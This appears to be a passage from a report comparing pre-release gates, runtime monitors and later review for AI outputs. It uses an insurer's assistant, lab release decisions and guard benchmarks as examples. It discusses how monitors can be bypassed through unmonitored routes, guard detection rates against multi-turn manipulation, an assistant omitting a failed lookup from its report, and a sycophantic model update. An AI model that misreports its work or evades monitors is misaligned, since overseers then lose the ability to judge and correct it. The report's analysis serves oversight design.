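Suppose the insurer's assistant tries to look up who manages the policy document, finds the register offline and drafts the reply anyway. If it doesn't mention the failed search, the benefits specialist may assume that the document has a manager and approve the reply. She has the authority to approve it, but the omission reduces her capacity to judge it. This is one reason for the gate to read the register directly instead of relying on the assistant's report. The laboratory could make the omission less likely by improving the model, but it can't appoint a manager for the insurer's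 document.

The sycophantic update shows a similar split inside a laboratory. Expert testers had noticed something wrong, but the people who decided to launch gave more weight to figures that didn't measure the fault. OpenAI later promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, which gives testers' doubts more influence. The promise would be even stronger if a named person had to answer those doubts in writing before a launch.

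### Who can check the decision

A laboratory that holds back a model loses sales and may lose its lead over competitors, so it has a reason to set a low bar for release. In Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the companies' temporary slowdowns a good first step, but asked for pacing that outsiders can predict and verify.

A developer can check a model by letting outsiders test it before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government bodies and other groups, and considered their results in its risk assessment. Outside tests are most useful when they can contradict the company's own. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, but Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. Another tester, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Without the outside results, readers would have seen only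 OpenAI's more reassuring ones.

Evaluators need access to a company, not just its model, to learn how it used test results. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slower development, and Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access, which Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) describes as permanent. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

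OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the report concerns an imminent release.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes these arrangements but argues that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company that set out to satisfy the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose. An evaluator inside the company could notice this, provided the company cannot keep the relevant meetings and messages out of the agreed scope.

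The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, extends some outside checking to more of the industry. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may at first have no common standard to apply. It is too early to know whether the auditors will examine individual release decisions.

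Evaluators and auditors can report a bad decision, but that doesn't give them the power to stop it. The US government has come closest to having that power in practice, by taking Fable 5 offline and asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A June executive order also asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Amodei wants legislation to go further by requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and by letting regulators block a model's release, internal use or training. Under his proposal, complying with the rules would not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care.

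Whoever does the checking would need a record much like the insurer's. It would identify the exact version of the model, the tests and their results, any known faults, the safeguards the decision relied on, and the person who made the decision. It should also state the standard the model had to meet, with a date showing that the company set it before seeing the results. An evaluator could then tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, or whether OpenAI had changed the standard in between.

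## Gates compared with monitoring and later review

A release gate acts before an output can harm anyone. An operator can also monitor a system while it runs, or release its outputs and deal with the mistakes found later.

| | Release gate | Monitoring | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | One draft, the request and the sources | An answer or a series of actions as it unfolds | What happened next, across many answers |
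| When it acts | Before the user has the output | While the system runs | Days or months later |
| Main costs | Checks and delay on every output; good outputs withheld | Constant computing; interrupted work | Harm in the meantime; investigation; compensation |
| Harm it can prevent or undo | All the harm from the outputs it stops | Whatever has not happened yet | Whatever someone can correct or pay for |

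Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly tells the customer that her plan covers the treatment, then starts to book it. A gate could stop the false statement before she reads it. A monitor could still stop the booking. Later review may begin only when she complains about the bill. The insurer can then pay it, but she can no longer choose a cheaper clinic.

### When a gate is worth its cost

The cost model below is a new and untested simplification, and the figures in it are invented. It uses these quantities:

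- p: the share of drafts that are faulty
- H: the harm a faulty output does
- f: the share of faulty drafts that the gate releases
- b: the share of good drafts that the gate blocks
- V: the value of a good output to the user
- d: the share of released faults that later review detects
- r: the share of the harm from a detected fault that someone can repair

With a gate alone, the average cost of a draft is pfH for false releases, plus (1 − p)bV for false blocks, plus the cost of checking. With later review alone, it is pH(1 − dr), plus the cost of reviewing. The gate is therefore better when

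pH(1 − f − dr) > (1 − p)bV + c

where c is the extra cost of checking a draft compared with reviewing it later.

The table applies this to two mistakes. In one, the assistant understates a customer's share of a bill by $500, which the insurer can refund. In the other, it wrongly tells a customer that her plan excludes an urgent treatment, and she puts off the treatment until her condition is worse.

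| | Understated bill | Wrong "not covered" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of drafts that are faulty, p | 2% | 2% |
| Harm, H | $500 | $10,000 |
| Faulty drafts released, f | 20% | 20% |
| Good drafts blocked, b | 10% | 10% |
| Value of a good output, V | $20 | $50 |
| Faults detected later, d | 90% | 20% |
| Harm repairable, r | 95% | 10% |
| Extra checking cost, c | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| **Harm the gate saves, pH(1 − f − dr)** | **−$0.55** | **$156.00** |
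| **Cost of the gate, (1 − p)bV + c** | **$2.46** | **$5.40** |

Later review repairs 85.5% of the harm from the understated bill, while the gate prevents only 80%, so later review would be better even if the gate cost nothing and never blocked a good draft. For the wrong "not covered" answer, the gate is much better, because later review repairs only 2% of the harm. The gate would still be better there if the figures contained large errors, which matters because nobody can measure the harm of a worsened illness exactly.

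Monitoring fits the same formula if f stands for the share of harm that the monitor fails to prevent. A monitor that catches 90% of faulty outputs, but only after half the harm has happened, has an f of 0.55 (1 − 0.9 × 0.5).

The model treats faults as independent, although one lapsed document can make many replies wrong at once. It also doesn't count what the insurer learns from mistakes as a benefit of later review.

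### What a perfect gate or monitor would need

Spending more on checks usually lowers f and b, but Amer and colleagues proved that no gate can avoid every error when no algorithm can decide the rule.

The proof shows that a perfect gate would give an algorithm for deciding the rule. Given any text, we can search through prompts and random choices until the model produces it. The search must end, because the theorem assumes a model that can produce every text. We then run the gate on the result, and a perfect gate returns the correct verdict. So if no algorithm can decide the rule, no gate can be perfect. In that case every gate must be wrong about infinitely many texts, because otherwise a finite list of corrections would make it perfect.

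This matters for agents that write programs. An agent might write a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the insurer's claims database if the calculation ever finishes. To check whether the program is safe, a gate must determine whether the calculation will finish, and Alan Turing's work of the 1930s implies that no algorithm can do that for every program.

A monitor has an easier task than a gate because it doesn't have to predict anything. It can let the calculation run and stop the program just before the deletion. Amer and colleagues show in their second theorem that a perfect monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for any finite series of actions, whether the series is forbidden. A list of named actions always meets this condition. The insurer could therefore use a monitor to enforce "the assistant never deletes a record" perfectly, even though no gate could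 do so by reading programs in advance.

The monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one before it takes effect. An agent with a second, unmonitored route to the database could bypass it. Harm may also come from actions that look ordinary, such as writing a file with dangerous contents.

The advantage disappears when the forbidden event is the delivery of a text. To stop the assistant from sending a forbidden sentence, a monitor must determine whether the sentence is forbidden, just as a gate must. The insurer therefore gains nothing in principle by calling its check on the coverage reply a monitor.

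The theorems also have limits that make them less discouraging than they sound:

- For a model with a maximum output length, a perfect gate exists in principle as a very long list, though nobody may know how to build it or afford to run it.
- For any fixed pattern of use, some gate blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one.
- If every program a model writes must finish within a known number of steps, a gate can test each one by running it.

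A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is trying to get past the gate. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output through, and λ the minimum loss from such an output. The expected loss per use is at least ασλ. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds a fifth of the time and does $50,000 of damage with each success, the loss averages at least $10 per use, however well the gate handles ordinary customers.

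The insurer's document, which has no owner, is a more ordinary problem than these. An algorithm could easily check whether the reply is right if someone recorded whether the document is in force.

### How much delay checking adds

Many automatic checks take a fraction of a second, so a gate need not be slow. *DeepContext* (2026) timed ten guards that look for attempts to manipulate a model over several turns of a conversation, and measured how many of 210 such attempts each guard caught. The study's own guard, also called DeepContext, carries a compact memory of the conversation from one turn to the next. The table shows six of the ten guards.

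| Guard | Average delay per turn | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 4 ms | 60% |
| DeepContext | 19 ms | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43 ms | 42% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 125 ms | 57% |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 235 ms | 40% |
| GPT-5 nano, used as a judge | 317 ms | 55% |

The slower guards were not more accurate. The figures for AWS and GPT-5 nano include network time, and DeepContext had an advantage because it was trained on data from some of the same collections. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites the same study for delays of up to 1,430 ms. That figure appears in the study's discussion of Granite Guardian, but the study's table of measurements lists 125 ms.

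How a guard works affects its speed. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guards took 19 ms on average when they gave a verdict directly. Letting them reason freely first increased that by 171%, to about 51 ms, while limiting the reasoning to one sentence increased it by 35%. Long conversations can add more delay. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), computing the signals that track risk over a conversation took 73 ms per turn after 8 turns but 1,743 ms after 128, on a single ordinary processor. The paper suggests computing them in the background to produce warnings, which would make them a monitor rather than a gate.

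A gate that checks whole replies has to wait for each reply to be completed, which often takes longer than the check itself. In tests for *AERIC* (2026), a study of monitoring during generation, a model with 8 billion parameters took about 1.2 seconds to write up to 64 tokens. At that speed, a 300-token reply takes nearly six seconds. A customer could start reading almost at once if the text appeared as it was written, but the gate makes her wait nearly six seconds, and a 125 ms check adds little to that.

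Khatri and colleagues express the difference as two formulas. With separate filters, the times add up:

total time = prompt filter + model + response filter + network delays

A probe that reads the model's activations during generation runs alongside the model, so the total time is just that of the slower of the two. One such probe ran in under 1 ms, while generation typically took 50 to 500 ms.

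Repeated checks during generation take more time than a single check at the end. *AERIC* measured the extra time for several monitors on the same 63 harmful requests. Its own monitor, which reads activations the model has already computed, added 2.3%. A separate guard built to check text as it is generated added 79%. Two guards built for finished text, which the study reran every eight tokens, added 159% and 217%.

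These delays are all small compared with the six minutes a benefits specialist needs. A customer deciding whether to book surgery can wait six seconds for a checked reply, so speed is a weak reason for the insurer to release coverage claims unchecked. Speed is a better reason in a voice call, where six seconds of silence would be awkward.

### Stopping an answer partway

A monitor that runs during generation can cut an answer short, so the service doesn't have to hold back every answer until it is complete. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained such a monitor on about 29,000 answers, labelling the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and every other word as benign. The monitor scores each new token and stops the answer once it has counted k harmful ones. A larger k means fewer false alarms, but more missed harmful answers and more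 harmful text on the screen before the stop. The monitor scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, after processing 18% of an answer on average, which is comparable to guards that process the whole answer.

Stopping an output 18% of the way through works well when the harm builds up, as in long instructions for making a weapon, but helps much less when a single sentence can cause the harm. In a 300-word reply about coverage, 18% is 54 words, more than enough to include "your plan covers the treatment".

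Stopping an output partway can even create an error, if it cuts off the condition that the customer's doctor must request authorisation first. *AERIC* also warns that automatic stops can leave confusing fragments, and it describes what to do after an alarm as an unsolved problem.

Monitors can also check for mistakes. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, had two models solve mathematics problems step by step while another model scored each step. The monitor raised an alarm the first time a score fell below a threshold. Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold from labelled examples, using conformal risk control and a stricter variant, to limit the share of correct solutions that set off an alarm. When the monitor caught a wrong solution, it raised the alarm about halfway through. A more complex statistical method caught more of the wrong solutions,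 but later.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistics. A scorer trained for word-by-word detection caught nearly all harmful answers, while a general-purpose guard caught fewer than 80% on a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke the model. Schirmer and colleagues also tested the weaker model's own confidence in its words, which doesn't require a separate scorer. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this signal caught around half of the wrong mathematics solutions, compared with more than 90% for the separate scorer.

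*AERIC*'s lightweight monitor raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens on 64% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 11% for the guard built to follow text as it appears. The comparison is uneven because the researchers tuned their own monitor to catch as much as possible while flagging no more than 10% of safe text, but left the other guard at its standard setting. The 64% also includes alarms on any requests that the model was about to refuse.

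None of these monitors would reliably stop the reply based on the ownerless document, because its text and the model's activations may look normal.

### When nobody can be traced

For later review to work, the customer has to notice that something went wrong and connect it to the assistant's reply. Someone at the insurer then has to establish that the reply was wrong, pay for the damage and correct the source. If nobody maintains the policy document, the complaints desk may be unable to find out whether the reply was right.

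In the cost model, this lowers d. Suppose that without anyone to confirm errors, the insurer detects only 30% of understated bills instead of 90%, and everything else stays the same. Later review then repairs 28.5% of the harm, and the gate saves

0.02 × $500 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.285) = $5.15

per draft. Its cost is still $2.46, so the gate is now better, even though the harm is as reversible as before. The insurer could refund the money, but it doesn't find out that it should.

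This argument works only for a gate that can still do its job when responsibility is untraceable. A judge would pass a reply that agrees with the ownerless document, so f would rise too, but the owner check would still work. For replies that rest on such a document, it blocks every faulty draft (f = 0) and every good one (b = 1). With the same figures and a negligible cost for the lookup, blocking them is worthwhile if

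p × $500 × (1 − 0.285) > (1 − p) × $20

which holds when the chance that the document is wrong exceeds about 5%. If later review still detected 90% of errors, that chance would have to exceed about 22%. Untraceable responsibility thus lowers the level of doubt at which the insurer should withhold a reply.

Monitoring falls between gates and later review. A monitor can stop a forbidden action without identifying who is responsible for it, but an alarm that calls for judgement still needs someone with the authority to respond.

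Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law, which can control risks by making people pay for harm afterwards or by setting safety rules in advance. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that decide between the two. For a law that would require insurers to run a release gate, some of these factors favor setting the rule in advance and others favor liability afterwards.

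| Factor | For the insurer's coverage replies |
|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The insurer knows its documents better than a regulator does, which favors liability |
| Whether the party can pay for the harm | A large insurer can pay, which favors liability |
| Whether it will face a claim | Many customers won't discover the error or be able to prove it, which favors prior rules |
| Administrative cost | Liability costs nothing to administer when no harm occurs, which favors liability |

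Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the argument into mathematics. Let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h

A party that faces only liability considers what it expects to pay. If q is the chance that someone sues after an accident and y is the party's assets, it minimises

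x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

When q is below 1, the party takes too little care. If each wrong reply does $10,000 of harm and an insurer expects claims for only one in ten, it has a financial reason to treat the harm from each as $1,000. One reason Shavell gives for a low q is that harm can be hard to trace to its source.

A regulator has a different weakness. It can't observe each party's risk, so it must set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. In Shavell's example, parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what happens as liability gets weaker.

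| Assets | Chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard if used with liability |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the standard. In the other rows, using both liability and the standard is best, and the standard can be lower because most parties take extra care to avoid being sued.

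Shavell (2012) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that negligence costs less to enforce because courts examine a party's conduct only after harm, while regulators check compliance whether or not harm occurs. If the insurer sends 100,000 replies a year and 2% are faulty, a gate must check all 100,000, while later review has at most 2,000 faults to look into. But if most of the 2,000 never come to light, part of that saving comes from leaving faults unexamined.

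Evidence suggests that AI makes a low q more likely. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, observes that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove that it caused the harm, or even to recognise that it did. One group that responded to NTIA's public consultation added that it can be hard to identify who introduced a fault, even when the harm is plain. NTIA does not estimate how many claims are lost this way.

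If the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that a treatment is covered, she gets a bill and has every reason to complain. But if it wrongly says that the treatment is not covered, she may pay for it herself or go without, and never learn of the mistake. Liability therefore gives the insurer little reason to prevent wrong refusals, and the insurer may even benefit from them, since each one saves it the cost of a treatment. If a law requires a gate for only one kind of coverage reply, it should be for refusals.

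Shavell's papers are theoretical and concern how society should make companies careful, so they don't settle how a careful company should arrange its own checks. An insurer that wants to treat its customers well has a reason to run the gate even when no one would sue.

### Errors that only use reveals

A serious objection to gates is that they can hide mistakes. When the insurer releases a reply, customers' bills and complaints eventually show whether it was right, but nobody learns whether a withheld reply would have been right. A gate that wrongly blocks every reply about physiotherapy could run for years without a complaint, because customers would see only a notice that the assistant can't answer.

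Amer and colleagues extend this to the rule itself. A restriction may suppress a warning or argument that would have exposed a flaw in it, so the absence of criticism in released outputs is poor evidence that the rule is sound. Telling users that a filter exists doesn't solve this, because they still can't see what it withheld. Amer and colleagues present this suppression as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in a particular system.

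Release reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in the company's tests, but its fault became obvious once the public used it. This supports early release only when the harm is small or repairable. The insurer shouldn't discover that a document has lapsed by seeing which patients go without treatment, especially since most of them would never report it.

Amer and colleagues recommend monitoring after deployment, ways to contest both refused and accepted outputs, and authority to change the rule. The insurer can also have a specialist check a random sample of withheld drafts. If 40 of 50 withheld physiotherapy replies are correct, the gate is blocking too many correct replies. Customers can help identify these errors if the notice gives them a way to challenge the block and someone who can change the rule reads their challenges.

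This works only if there is a right answer. When a draft is withheld because its document has no owner, the specialist may not be able to tell whether the block was a mistake. Finding an owner then makes it possible to correct both the gate and the reply.

### Combining the methods

Most operators don't have to choose. If the insurer already reviews mistakes afterwards, adding a gate is worthwhile when

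pH(1 − f)(1 − dr) > (1 − p)bV + the full cost of checking

because the gate now saves only the harm that later review would have left unrepaired. Suppose that checking costs $1 a draft and reviewing costs $0.50.

| Mistake | Harm the added gate saves | Cost of the gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Understated bill, errors traceable | $1.16 | $2.96 |
| Understated bill, errors hard to trace | $5.72 | $2.96 |
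| Wrong "not covered" | $156.80 | $5.90 |

Adding later review to an existing gate saves pfHdr per draft, which is $1.71 for the traceable bill and $0.80 for the wrong "not covered". Both savings exceed the $0.50 cost of review. These figures assume that later review is as good at finding faults the gate missed as it is at finding other faults. That is optimistic, because a mistake subtle enough to pass the gate may also be hard to notice afterwards.

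Shavell's result about joint use has a practical counterpart here. Where customers notice errors and the insurer can correct them, the gate can be more lenient. Where they can't, it has to be as strict as if there were no later review at all. The insurer could divide the work as follows:

| Output | Before release | While the system runs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Fixed rules | Nothing further | Complaints |
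| Estimate of a bill | Fixed rules and a lenient judge | Nothing further | Refunds, and a correction to the price list |
| "Covered" | Owner check and a validated judge | Nothing further | Complaints and a random sample |
| "Not covered" | The same checks, then a specialist | Nothing further | A random sample, since few customers will complain |
| Cancelling a policy | A person's approval | A monitor that blocks any cancellation without one | A regular audit |

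Some of the checks can run while the model is writing. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) proposes a design in which the model starts its answer while a guard examines the request. If the guard finds a problem, it interrupts the model, which starts again with the guard's explanation. The restart delays only flagged requests, so the average delay is small when problems are rare. If the insurer's guard flagged 2% of requests and each restart took six seconds, the average delay would be 0.12 seconds per request.

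The insurer could look up the documents' owners in the same way, as soon as the search returns the documents. The lookup would normally finish long before the draft does, but the gate must still hold the text until the lookup is complete.

Later review should also change what the gate does. When a complaint is justified, the insurer can use its approval records to find every other reply based on the same version of the document, and contact those customers before they book. It can then add the case to the labelled examples used to set the judge's threshold.

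Finding wrong refusals takes a more active search. Each month, a specialist could recheck 300 randomly chosen "not covered" replies against the plan's terms rather than the assistant's sources. If none is wrong, the true error rate among these replies is probably below 1%. If three are wrong, the insurer should phone those three customers that day, then look for others the sample missed.
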